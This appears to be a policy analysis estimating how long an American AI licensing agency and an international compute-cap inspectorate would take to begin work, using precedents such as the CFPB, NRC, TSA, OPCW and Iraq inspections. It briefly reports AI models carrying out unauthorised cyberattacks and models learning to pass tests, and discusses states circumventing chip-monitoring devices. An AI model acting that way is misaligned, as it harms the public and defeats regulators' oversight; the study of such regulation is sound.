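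Inheriting staff and powers does not always make an agency fast. The CFPB took over powers from seven agencies and drew about a third of its staff from them, yet it needed a year to open. The OPCW inherited nobody and had inspectors at work in under ten weeks. Inheritance probably helped the NRC and the IAEA's safeguards department more than the CFPB because they each had a whole unit already doing the job, whereas the CFPB collected individual volunteers from several agencies.

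Transfers also reduce output somewhat. Dunton reports a 2019 estimate by the Institute for Government, a British think tank, that when a government reorganises its departments, 20% of the staff become 20% less productive for ten months. This lowers a department's output by about 4% over that period. The loss is small compared with the time needed to recruit and train a new workforce, though Dunton adds that reorganisations can take much longer than ten months.

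A larger drawback is that inherited staff bring the old agency's habits. Congress had split the AEC because its two roles conflicted, but four of the NRC's first five commissioners had been AEC officials or advisers, and the new executive director had been the AEC's deputy director of regulation. Most of the staff came from the AEC too. The NRC continued to rely heavily on power companies to find and correct their own faults, and it sometimes replaced proposed fines with milder sanctions. GAO thought it was too much to expect staff to re-examine policies they had shaped. That left the job to the commissioners, who did not do it. Their start was difficult, though, because within two months of the NRC's opening, cracks turned up in safety pipes at several plants and a major fire broke out at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

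The TSA had trouble even though it hired its own people, which suggests that inherited staff were not the whole problem. In January 2003 GAO wrote that the TSA could create a good culture from the outset, unlike agencies that have to change an existing one. It praised the agency's "impressive start" on measurable goals and on performance agreements for its staff. Two years later the department's inspector general still saw no improvement in how well passenger screeners did their jobs.

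The Iraq inspections suggest that some of an agency's habits come from its rules. The first nuclear team, in May 1991, included experienced IAEA safeguards staff, and within months the IAEA's inspectors exposed a nuclear programme that routine safeguards had missed. Their wider powers and better intelligence probably mattered more than who was on the team.

An agency that inherits its staff may need longer to change. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2007), testimony given on the department's fourth anniversary, cites earlier work on mergers and acquisitions to estimate that a large organisation needs five to seven years or more to transform successfully. Congress had the NRC audited after five years, so the poor result may partly reflect how early the audit came. But the auditors found that the NRC had only recently begun the self-appraisal it should have made at the start, which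 suggests that it lost much of the five years.

### Preparation, deadlines and money

The OPCW had the longest preparatory period in the table, 52 months, and began inspections one to two months after its legal start. The Iraq and Syria missions began as quickly with almost no preparation of their own, so a fast start does not require a long preparatory period. Long preparation may also not be enough to ensure a fast start. The EU AI Office had two years between the AI Act's entry into force and the start of its enforcement powers, and in the second year its safety unit still had no head.

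Preparation also moves work to before the legal start, so the table does not count it. The OPCW's first inspection came 53 months after its treaty was signed, a longer gap than any other body in the table had between its legal start and its first output.

Governments can also prepare while lawmakers are still debating. The US Treasury started planning the CFPB two months before Dodd-Frank passed. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's guidance, *Setting Up a New Arm's-Length Body (ALB)*, requires a department to have an approved business case and to have dealt with the legislation before it starts work on the project plan. This protects public money if Parliament changes its mind, but it lengthens the time between a law's passage and the agency's opening.

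The TSA hired 44,000 screeners in 12 months because it had a fixed deadline and plenty of money. Under the same law, however, it could not get enough explosives detection machines built and installed in 13 months, even with that money.

The TSA spent heavily, but according to GAO, its leaders told Congress that late funding and restrictions on its use had undermined their ability to meet the deadlines. They argued that temporary budget laws cause particular problems for a new agency because it has no money left over from earlier years.

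Funding shortages slow new agencies more predictably than ample funding speeds them up. The UK Health Security Agency faced financial uncertainty and large cuts in its first year, which made it hard to recruit even board members, according to the Institute for Government's *Why new public bodies fail*. The OPCW froze hiring because it was short of money. The CFPB had a secure income and did not spend all of it, but still added only about 77 people a quarter in its second year.

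Deadlines also influence what an agency does first. When money or staff ran short, the OPCW postponed industry inspections and the TSA left ports and railways for later, because neither task had a pressing deadline.

Agencies and governments tend to finish shortly before a deadline. The TSA had its screeners in place on the last day, the CFPB issued its main mortgage rule 11 days early, and Japan brought its safeguards agreement into force six days early. Geithner chose the latest opening date for the CFPB that the law allowed without an extension. Several of the table's figures therefore reflect the time lawmakers allowed, and are weak evidence of whether an agency could have been faster.

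### A head in post

The CFPB began supervising nonbanks the day after Obama appointed a director. The delay came from the wording of Dodd-Frank, which made that power depend on having a director. This supports the idea that a new agency needs a head in post, but an agency whose powers do not depend on its head would not have faced the same legal barrier.

Broader evidence links vacancies to worse performance. *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance* (Richardson, Piper and Lewis, 2025) used a 2020 survey in which senior federal officials rated the agencies they worked with most on a five-point scale. It combined the ratings into one score per agency, adjusting for how strictly each official rated, and the scores ranged from −1.96 to 1.41. It then compared the scores of 125 agencies with the number of months since January 2017 that the relevant Senate-confirmed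 post had lacked a confirmed holder, which averaged 18 out of a possible 42.

Each vacant year was associated with a score 0.14 to 0.17 lower, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The estimates held after controlling for several other factors, including whether the agency's work was a presidential priority and whether officials saw the agency as liberal or conservative. Most of the loss appears to come early. The rounded coefficients for a curved relationship imply a loss of about 0.29 in the first vacant year, 0.18 in the second and 0.06 in the third. Piper and Lewis (2022) found a larger effect, in which agencies with vacancies of three to four years were rated about one standard deviation lower.

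Richardson and colleagues argue that acting agency heads avoid reforms they will not be there to finish, and that staff and outside groups hold back until they know who will be in charge. Their example is the Office of Personnel Management, which processes federal retirement claims by hand. Automating the work would take years and the cooperation of hundreds of agencies, so an acting director has little reason to start.

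This reasoning probably applies more strongly to new agencies, because almost everything they do is a long project and they have no long-serving deputy to keep them running. But the study covers established agencies under one administration, and only 9.1% of the officials invited completed the survey. It shows a correlation, and an unmeasured factor could cause both long vacancies and low ratings.

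According to the Niskanen Center, however, Amanda Rutherford and Taha Hameduddin found that senior officials report higher satisfaction and are less likely to want to leave when political appointee positions are vacant. Satisfied staff might keep a new agency stable, but they don't necessarily perform better, and they may be satisfied because nobody is asking them to change anything.

A confirmed head is not enough by itself. The NRC had commissioners from the beginning, but GAO still traced much of its poor performance to weak leadership. The commissioners set no measurable goals and left most policymaking to the staff. They also disagreed about whether the executive director was really in charge of the agency's main offices. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky thought the underlying problem was that the five commissioners disagreed so much that the chairman had no majority.

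GAO concluded that a single administrator would set goals and settle issues faster, but that nuclear policy could change abruptly with each new administrator. It preferred to have a commission make policy and a stronger chairman run the agency. A single head probably gets a new agency running faster, but much can then depend on filling that one post, as it did at the CFPB.

### Skills and cooperation

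The TSA trained its screeners in about three weeks of classes and supervised work, so it could hire from the whole labour market. The EU AI Office needed people who understand advanced AI models, and took about two years to reach the staff numbers planned for its first day. These two cases fit the idea that a new agency grows more slowly when its work takes years to learn.

Rare skills seem to delay an agency mainly when it has to compete for them with fixed salaries and slow procedures. Inspecting Iraq's secret uranium enrichment programme took as much expertise as almost any task in the table, yet the inspectors started within six weeks. Governments and the IAEA lent people who already had the knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute, which has freer rules on pay and nationality than its European counterpart, also recruited scarce specialists faster.

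An attractive mission can also help. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces Britain's official economic forecasts, recruited a strong senior team because its purpose excited people, according to the Institute for Government. The institute also says the Trade Remedies Authority, which advises on protecting British industry from unfair imports, first needed technical experts as leaders because Britain had not done this work for decades. It could turn to gradual improvement once it had more specialists on its staff.

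Cooperation from those inspected matters most for verification bodies. Syria consented quickly to inspection, while the Euratom states delayed it for a long time. But cooperation doesn't reliably predict how effective inspectors will be when tested. Iraq obstructed its inspectors more than any other government in the table, yet they caught it moving enrichment equipment within three months. Syria let inspectors watch the destruction of its declared weapons, but they had no similar early success with the undeclared ones.

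Domestic and regional agencies depend on cooperation too. The European Court of Auditors' *Future of EU agencies* (2020) found that a lack of support from member states, industry, the European Commission or other agencies kept some EU agencies from fully performing their role. The auditors held more than 250 interviews and received 1,000 survey replies from people who deal with the agencies. The agencies supplied the list of people to survey, and their managers have an interest in blaming others, but the same problem appeared across a much larger group of agencies than the one in the table.

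### Limits of the sample

Ten cases are too few to separate this many causes, especially since the causes often occur together. The OPCW had a long time to prepare, members who had joined voluntarily and a staff of trained chemists. The Syria mission had experienced inspectors, a small task and the threat of force. Any of these could explain why the two were fast. Counterexamples are more informative, because a single fast agency that lacked a given advantage shows that the advantage is not necessary.

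The table also leaves out agencies that failed early. The five with long records are famous partly because they lasted and had important work. Britain's Independent Commission on Civil Aviation Noise closed within three years because politicians, civil servants and its own leaders never agreed on its purpose, according to the Institute for Government. Two years after the Trade Remedies Authority launched, ministers cut back its power to bind the government. Between 2000 and 2023, British governments set up two to 12 public bodies a year and abolished many more.

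Others took years to open. Congress authorised the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, in 1990, but the board did not begin work until January 1998. That delay was about seven times the longest opening time in the table. The table's range of four days to 12 months excludes such cases, but an estimate of how long a new agency takes to open should allow for them.

Survival is also weak evidence of success. By 2020 the EU had 37 decentralised agencies and had wound up only one, the European Agency for Reconstruction, according to the European Court of Auditors. Only seven of the 37 had a clause in their founding law for closing them. Parliament had rejected both of the agency mergers that the Commission proposed in the previous ten years. The British record suggests that weak agencies disappear, whereas in the EU they may continue. Studying only surviving agencies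 therefore creates more bias in some places than in others.

The sample also favours agencies created in a crisis. The TSA, the CFPB and the Iraq inspections all followed one, and the urgency probably brought them money and political support. The European Court of Auditors notes that the EU also set up or expanded a significant number of its agencies in response to crises, including those for financial supervision and border control. A government acting on a forecast of danger might have less support.

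Headcount is a poor measure of capacity. The TSA had 44,000 screeners before anyone could show that they found more weapons, and the EU AI Office's total includes people who promote AI research. Staff skill may matter more. Richardson and colleagues found that agencies whose staff other officials had rated as more skilled under the previous administration performed markedly better in 2020. The performance ratings are also opinions, though Republican and Democratic officials broadly agreed about which agencies did well (a correlation of 0.47). The table has no comparable figures for skill, and its column on tested effectiveness mixes audits, covert tests and wars.

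Several of the findings may hold only in the United States, because all three domestic regulators with long records are American, and so is the research on vacancies. A British minister can appoint the chair of a new institute without a Senate vote, and the AI taskforce got its chair this way within two months. British evidence also indicates that starting up takes a long time. The Institute for Government warns that a departmental reorganisation takes at least two years to bring concrete benefits, and The Independent quotes its 2019 finding that a new department will not run at full capacity "for months, if not years". Those estimates are for ministries assembled mostly from existing staff, which have an easier start than a regulator with a new field to supervise.

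## Estimated start-up times for an AI licensing agency and a compute-cap inspectorate

An American agency that licenses AI models would probably issue its first properly reviewed licence a little over three years after its founding law. Interim rules and quick appointments might cut that to about 15 months, while a long vacancy at the top and slow rule-writing could extend it to almost six years. International inspectors enforcing a compute cap could start counting AI chips within weeks of gaining access, but under the Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors gained access more than four years after governments signed. These are rough estimates based on a handful of cases.

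### Time to the first licence

A simple formula adds up the steps:

> Time to first reviewed licence = time to fund and appoint + the longer of hiring time and rule-writing time + review time

An agency needs money and a head before it can do much else. It can then hire staff and write rules at the same time, so only the slower of the two adds to the total. After that it has to examine an application. This total is the time to the agency's first output, not to its full operating capacity.

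If the AI licensing agency needed 300 technical staff, it would take about 12 months to hire them at the CFPB's 2012 pace. The CFPB gained a net total of roughly 26 employees a month in the 2012 financial year, according to figures in Inside Mortgage Finance's *CFPB Staff Levels Jump 46 Percent, Bureau’s Financial Report Reveals* (2012). The assumed 300 is more than the 160 to 200 that advocates of stricter enforcement have suggested for parts of the EU AI Office, which does not license models.

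Twelve months is optimistic, because the CFPB's growth included lawyers, managers and support staff. Only 46.9% of its employees worked in supervision, enforcement and fair lending. If technical staff made up the same share of the AI agency, it would need about 640 people in all, and hiring them at 26 a month would take 25 months.

AI specialists are also harder to recruit than bank examiners. Britain's AI Security Institute and its predecessor gained only three to four technical staff a month between June 2023 and August 2025. At that rate, hiring 300 would take more than seven years, and an agency would have to recruit about three times as fast to hire them within 30 months. The institute was not trying to reach 300, so an agency that was might recruit faster.

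### How long American rules take

The US government publishes an agenda twice a year of the rules its agencies are working on. The campaign group Public Citizen used about 20 years of these agendas to time "economically significant" rules, broadly those with an effect on the economy of at least $100 million a year. *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, gives an average of about 2.5 years from a rule's first appearance in the agenda. Public Citizen's press release, *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), gives 2.4 years.

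Rulemaking times vary widely around the average. Rules finished in 2015 had taken 3.4 years, and those finished in the first part of 2016 had taken 3.8, according to Public Citizen's *Unsafe Delays* (2016). The Environmental Protection Agency took almost four years to finish a typical major rule, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration took 12. Rules that began with an extra round of public notice took over four years on average. The extra round may not cause the delay, Legal Planet notes, because agencies may use it mainly for rules that are already complicated or contentious.

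Cutting formal White House review would save little time. It took up an average of 5.8% of the rulemaking process in the years covered by a Legal Planet analysis, which is less than two months for a rule that takes 30 months. Informal pressure from the White House may delay rules further, but nobody has good data on it.

Some sources give much shorter times because they start counting later. According to the American Action Forum, a think tank often critical of regulation, the Clinton administration finished an efficiency rule for washing machines 97 days after proposing it. Public Citizen's *Shining a Light on the “Midnight Rule” Boogeyman* (2016) counts more than six years for the same rule, including the hearings and requests for comment that came before the final text. A new agency would also have to do this early work, so the longer measure fits it better.

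The CFPB's first major mortgage rule took about 30 months, even though the agency inherited a draft. An AI agency would also have to define terms that no law yet defines. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents that affect critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

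### Fast, middle and slow estimates

The table applies the formula to three sets of cases. All figures are in months from the signing of the law.

| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund and appoint | 2: the British AI taskforce gets a chair | 7: the CFPB gets its pay and personnel systems working | 18: the CFPB gets a director |
| Hire 300 technical staff | 12: CFPB growth in 2012 | 12: the same | 25: the same, with support staff |
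| Write rules | 2: the White House finishes its 2026 framework for AI models | 30: average major US rule | 46: average major rule finished in early 2016 |
| Review | 1: US officials clear the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 in 12 days, rounded up | 3: the US AI institute publishes a test after getting access to models | 6: the British institute publishes its first tests after becoming permanent |
| **Total** | **15** | **40** | **70** |

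If Congress passed a licensing law in mid-2027, the agency would issue its first licence in autumn 2028 on the fast estimate, late 2030 on the middle one, and spring 2033 on the slow one.

In the middle case, rule-writing takes much longer than hiring, so halving the staff to 150 would not bring the first licence any sooner. If Congress allowed interim rules, which take effect while the agency is still collecting comments, the 18 months between the end of hiring and the end of rule-writing would disappear, and the total would fall from 40 months to 22. This only works if the agency can hire at the CFPB's pace. At the British institute's pace, it would have about 100 specialists after 30 months and would have to start reviewing with a third of its planned team.

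The formula overestimates how long the CFPB took. Seven months to set up and 30 for an average rule would put the first mortgage rule 37 months after the law, but the bureau needed just under 30. It had the Federal Reserve's draft and could prepare while its personnel system was still incomplete, so an AI agency with a ready draft might also finish several months sooner than the middle estimate. The review times could be too short, because the two government institutes tested models with their developers' consent and did not have to justify refusing a licence to a company that might sue.

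The time needed to review every firm depends on how many the law covers. Khan counts roughly five leading American developers, and with five review teams the agency could review all of them in its first round. The EU's first formal requests went to more than 30 companies. Reviewing 30 firms in groups of five, at three months a group, would take 18 months, and on the middle estimate the last firm would get its decision 55 months after the law. Broadband Breakfast reports that the AI Kill Switch Act applies only to systems that cost over $100 million to train and whose operators earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It would therefore cover very few firms and would miss a dangerous model from a smaller company.

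These totals exclude the time Congress takes to pass a law. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and may get help from some Republicans, but AP also reports that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

### Three paths for a compute-cap treaty

The licensing estimate could also apply to a national compute cap, but an international cap would need a treaty. Governments would have to negotiate and ratify it, prepare an inspectorate, declare their chips and data centres, and admit the inspectors. The table shows how long earlier bodies took, in months unless stated otherwise.

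| Milestone | Iraq 1991 | OPCW | IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the count | Security Council resolution, April 1991 | Signature, January 1993 | Treaty enters into force, March 1970 |
| Terms become binding | 3 days | 52 | At once, but each state still needs its own agreement |
| First inspection | 42 days | 53 | 23 or less |
| Main declared sites covered | 7, for chemical weapons stores | 61, for weapons sites | 93, for the large industrial states |
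| Wider coverage | 32 or more, for long-term monitoring | Industry not covered after 131 | Not complete after 54 years |

If a compute treaty signed in January 2028 followed the OPCW's timeline, its first inspection would take place in June 2032. If negotiations took nine months, the time IAEA members needed for their model agreement, the first inspection would come a little over five years after talks began.

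A compute treaty might enter into force faster than the chemical weapons treaty, which needed 65 ratifications. Far fewer countries have large numbers of AI chips, and a treaty could take effect once the most important of them had joined. Chemical plants were also concentrated in a few countries. By the end of 1997, four members had declared two-thirds of the Schedule 2 plants that were subject to inspection, according to the OPCW. But each country whose membership was required for a compute treaty would have great bargaining power, as West Germany and Japan did in the safeguards talks of the 1970s.

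After ratification, the inspectors would depend on declarations. Most of the OPCW's first members missed the deadline for their declarations, some by at least seven months. Members were also late with smaller obligations, and by the end of 1997 only 55 of the 105 had told the OPCW where its inspection teams could enter the country. If members of a compute treaty were as late, its inventory would be missing chips for most of its first year, and a missing declaration could be either an oversight or an attempt to hide a data centre.

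Only the Iraq path leads to inspections within weeks, and it required a defeated country and a threat of force. A severe AI accident could produce similar urgency. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) cites the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that large threats can bring rivals to cooperate relatively quickly. But the two strongest AI powers are the United States and China, and no Security Council resolution could disarm either against its will.

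### Counting chips and checking what they do

Inspectors could do part of the job almost at once. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing security cameras to make sure that none are removed. This requires access but no new technology. Intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centres are, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary. The paper also cites START I, the US–Soviet nuclear arms treaty, under which inspectors made hundreds of site visits in the first few years.

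Smaller sites make the count harder. Developers can spread one training run over several data centres, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to watch facilities with as few as 5,000 chips. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 5,000 chips would reach a cap of 10²⁶ operations in under eight months on their own. They would therefore track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding secret data centres.

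Even a full count of chips does not show whether anybody has broken a cap, because the same chips can train a new model or answer users' questions. One way to check is "compute accounting", in which the operator records everything its chips have done and inspectors rerun a sample of the work to confirm the record. If the confirmed work uses up nearly all the available chip time, too little is left for a secret training run. The rerun has to happen in a computing centre that all parties trust not to leak their secrets, and no such centre exists.

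The OPCW had a comparable problem with laboratories. By the end of 1997, 26 laboratories wanted its approval to analyse samples, but only eight had passed three proficiency tests in a row. The laboratories used established chemistry, whereas the builders of a trusted computing centre would have to invent some of their methods.

Inspectors could also rely on security features in the chips themselves or on devices attached to them. Ideal versions of the on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop, according to an estimate cited in the draft treaty, and weaker versions might be ready within months. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one type of attached device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to circumvent both kinds of technology until much more research has been done. They think staff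 interviews and whistleblower protections could start with relatively little preparation, though such methods fail if everyone involved stays loyal or lies well.

An enforceable cap therefore takes as long as the slower of the political and technical paths. On the OPCW's path, governments that began the research at signature would have more than four years to finish it, which covers most of the two-to-five-year range. On the Iraq path, inspectors might count chips after six weeks but have to wait another two years or more for a reliable way to check what the chips had computed.

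### What advocates and critics expect

The published estimates mostly cover single steps. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would have CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release. Khan calls this a "multi-year build" because it requires evaluation methods, measures of dangerous capabilities and certified private auditors that do not yet exist. OpenAI proposes to phase in the duties, starting mandatory evaluations only when CAISI has enough expertise.

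Lawmakers have proposed shorter deadlines. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would give the new office 180 days to put its regulations and reporting systems in place, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong. That is one-fifth of the average time for a major rule. The office would also have to license private evaluators, review incident reports and collect fees. An earlier bill would have required the Energy Department to launch standardised tests of advanced systems within 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

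The draft SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican published late in 2026, allows 18 months for most of its measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates it the strongest of three competing bills but says its biggest problem is time, because 18 months is very long at the current pace of AI development. By the estimates above, 18 months is too short for an agency that has to write ordinary rules, but would be enough for one that uses interim rules and hires quickly.

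*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) places trial inspections of data centres in the fifth phase of its plan and calls them a long-term goal. As a precedent, it cites the model inspection agreement that the IAEA's members reached some 13 years after founding the agency. That comparison overstates how long the IAEA took to begin inspections, since it was inspecting reactors under simpler rules by 1962.

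Specialists in testing are the most cautious about the quality of early results. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) include the former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and the former chief AI adviser of the federal standards institute. They write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that nobody has evaluated the most advanced models at scale and that any new body's early results would deserve only provisional confidence. Even an agency that issued its first licence on time would therefore have little basis for saying how safe the model was.

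### Comparison with the pace of AI

One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every four months, it will double three times while an agency spends 12 months starting up, and nine times if the agency takes 36 months. The table assumes a model that can handle a one-day task at the start and a working year of 250 days. It also includes a slower doubling rate for comparison.

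| Time to first licence | Task length if it doubles every 4 months | Task length if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 days | 3 days |
| 15 months (fast estimate) | 13 days | 4 days |
| 36 months | 2 years | 35 days |
| 40 months (middle estimate) | 4 years | 52 days |
| 70 months (slow estimate) | about 740 years | 4 years |

The 740 years in the last row mainly show that nobody should extend the trend that far. The measure is also limited because most of the test tasks are in programming and similar fields where a computer can score the answer. A model that succeeds half the time may be far too unreliable to do the work unsupervised. Testers have few tasks that take a person weeks, so they cannot measure the strongest models precisely. Above all, task length does not measure danger, and a model that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as hard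 to review.

The recent past gives a less exact but more solid comparison. In late 2024, according to AP, people knew AI mainly for simple jobs such as looking up information and generating images. Two years later, leading models were solving complex problems on their own and had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. A licensing agency founded by Congress in December 2024 would, by the middle estimate, issue its first licence in April 2028. It would have designed its rules around systems that were out of date before it finished hiring.

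This problem would return after the agency opened. The agency would have to publish changes to its binding rules and consider comments before it could replace a test that models had learned to pass. Even if each revision took only 97 days from proposal to final text, as the washing-machine rule did, the length of tasks models can complete would nearly double in that time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest approving a developer's testing process and monitoring it continuously, because a certificate for one model at one moment soon goes out of date. Such rules would stay current longer, but inspectors would find it harder to tell when a company had broken them.

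A law can also change how fast AI advances while the agency is starting up. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast developers' models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Under a licensing law, companies could still make progress internally, but each month of delay at the agency would cost them money and put pressure on the agency to approve models quickly.

### Four shortcuts and their costs

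**Building on an existing institute.** CAISI already has a director, a budget and contacts with the developers. Giving it the licensing job could remove most of the seven months for funding and appointments and cut the middle estimate from 40 months to about 33, but rule-writing would take just as long. Khan warns that CAISI would have to evaluate models, set standards, certify auditors and measure AI's contribution to its own development all at once, and that new agencies commonly underperform when they start several functions together. A House draft implied a budget of about $100 million a year. Khan expects salaries and secure facilities to strain that budget more than computing would, because special hiring powers speed up recruitment but don't close the pay gap with industry.

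CAISI would also carry over its working habits, as the NRC's staff did. It has worked with developers on a voluntary basis, and under OpenAI's blueprint it would develop its methods with the firms it measures. Khan would let industry contribute to the methods but leave the final decision to the public body.

The United States has already tried something like interim licensing without a licensing law. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an executive order on advanced AI that disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to remove two Anthropic models from public access. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The first approval therefore came 36 days after the order, according to the Center for American Progress's *The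 Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The administration finished its written framework in early August.

This is much faster than any estimate in the table, and it shows that officials can hold back a model almost immediately when a company is willing to comply or afraid to refuse. But the administration did not publish the framework, and no statute set out what a model had to achieve or how a company could appeal. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that a president could use such a system to favour a political ally or a company in which his family had invested. It gives no example of this happening, but secret standards would make such favouritism hard to detect.

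Congress could write limits into an interim power. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order against a model. A final order would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would expire after 90 days unless renewed, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Such orders can stop a single, obviously dangerous model, but they do not replace routine review of the others.

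The law also has to settle what happens when reviewers miss their deadline. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer could release the model anyway, so the check would be weakest when the agency was busiest. Khan suggests an automatic, time-limited extension. That would protect the public better in the first years, but an understaffed new agency could then hold up the industry for months.

**Borrowed staff.** Like the Iraq inspections, an AI agency could start with borrowed specialists, who could come from national laboratories, universities and AI companies. Borrowing shortens only the hiring step, so in the middle estimate it saves no time unless Congress also speeds up the rules. An agency with interim rules, an existing institute and borrowed reviewers would still need about two months of preparation and three of review, or five months in all.

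SCSP (2023), a technology and national security think tank, compared ways of staffing a small AI regulator. Part-time outside reviewers would be cheap and bring skills from industry and universities, but there might be too few of them and they might have conflicts of interest. A federally funded research centre would offer more lasting expertise and fewer conflicts, but it might cost as much and still struggle to attract people for the long term. Staff on loan from security agencies would know about weapons and cyberattacks, but Khan notes that the government lacks the clearances and data-sharing arrangements to use them in this role.

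With so few large developers, the government could also do the reviews itself. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on independent private organisations to assess models. Khan thinks a government team could be quicker to set up, because the market for qualified auditors hardly exists, and more independent, because companies pay their own auditors. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies.

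Officials planned both the CFPB and the OPCW before their legal start. A year of drafting before enactment could cut the middle estimate to about 28 months. A rule on public reporting is the easiest part to prepare, since California's law and the EU's code of practice already contain templates. For a treaty, Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects and contests in which experts try to defeat verification devices. Governments can run both before any negotiation, and the main risk is wasting the money if no treaty follows.

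Preparation carries much less risk than promising early that the agency will be ready. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the most severe AI risks once a complete federal system is in place. If Congress cancelled the state laws on the day it founded the agency, California's rules on safety plans and incident reports could lapse about 40 months before the first federal licence. Khan regards this gap as the main danger in the blueprint. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three leading bills of late 2026 would override stronger state laws.

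### The objection that AI is different

Nuclear, chemical and financial agencies are a better guide to AI for some steps in the formula than for others. Senators confirm an agency head, officials answer public comments and parliaments ratify treaties in much the same way whatever the subject, so there is little reason to expect those steps to go faster for AI. Together they make up most of the middle estimate and nearly all of the OPCW's 53 months.

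Hiring and review would differ more from the precedents. The OPCW could train experienced chemists as inspectors in 20 weeks because chemists agreed on what nerve agent was and how to detect it. Reviewers of AI models have no settled tests for whether people could lose control of a system, so reviews could take much longer than the one to six months in the table. However, there are few leading developers, so a few good teams could cover all of them, whereas the OPCW had to deal with thousands of chemical plants.

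AI might also speed up the agency's own work. OpenAI's blueprint suggests using AI in technical assessments, and Scher and Thiergart describe systems that both sides of a treaty trust to check a model without revealing its secrets. The agency would first have to be sure that the reviewing system was reliable, and it would face the same shortage of tests. Automation would help most with routine work that officials can check, such as summarising comments on draft rules or comparing chip inventories.
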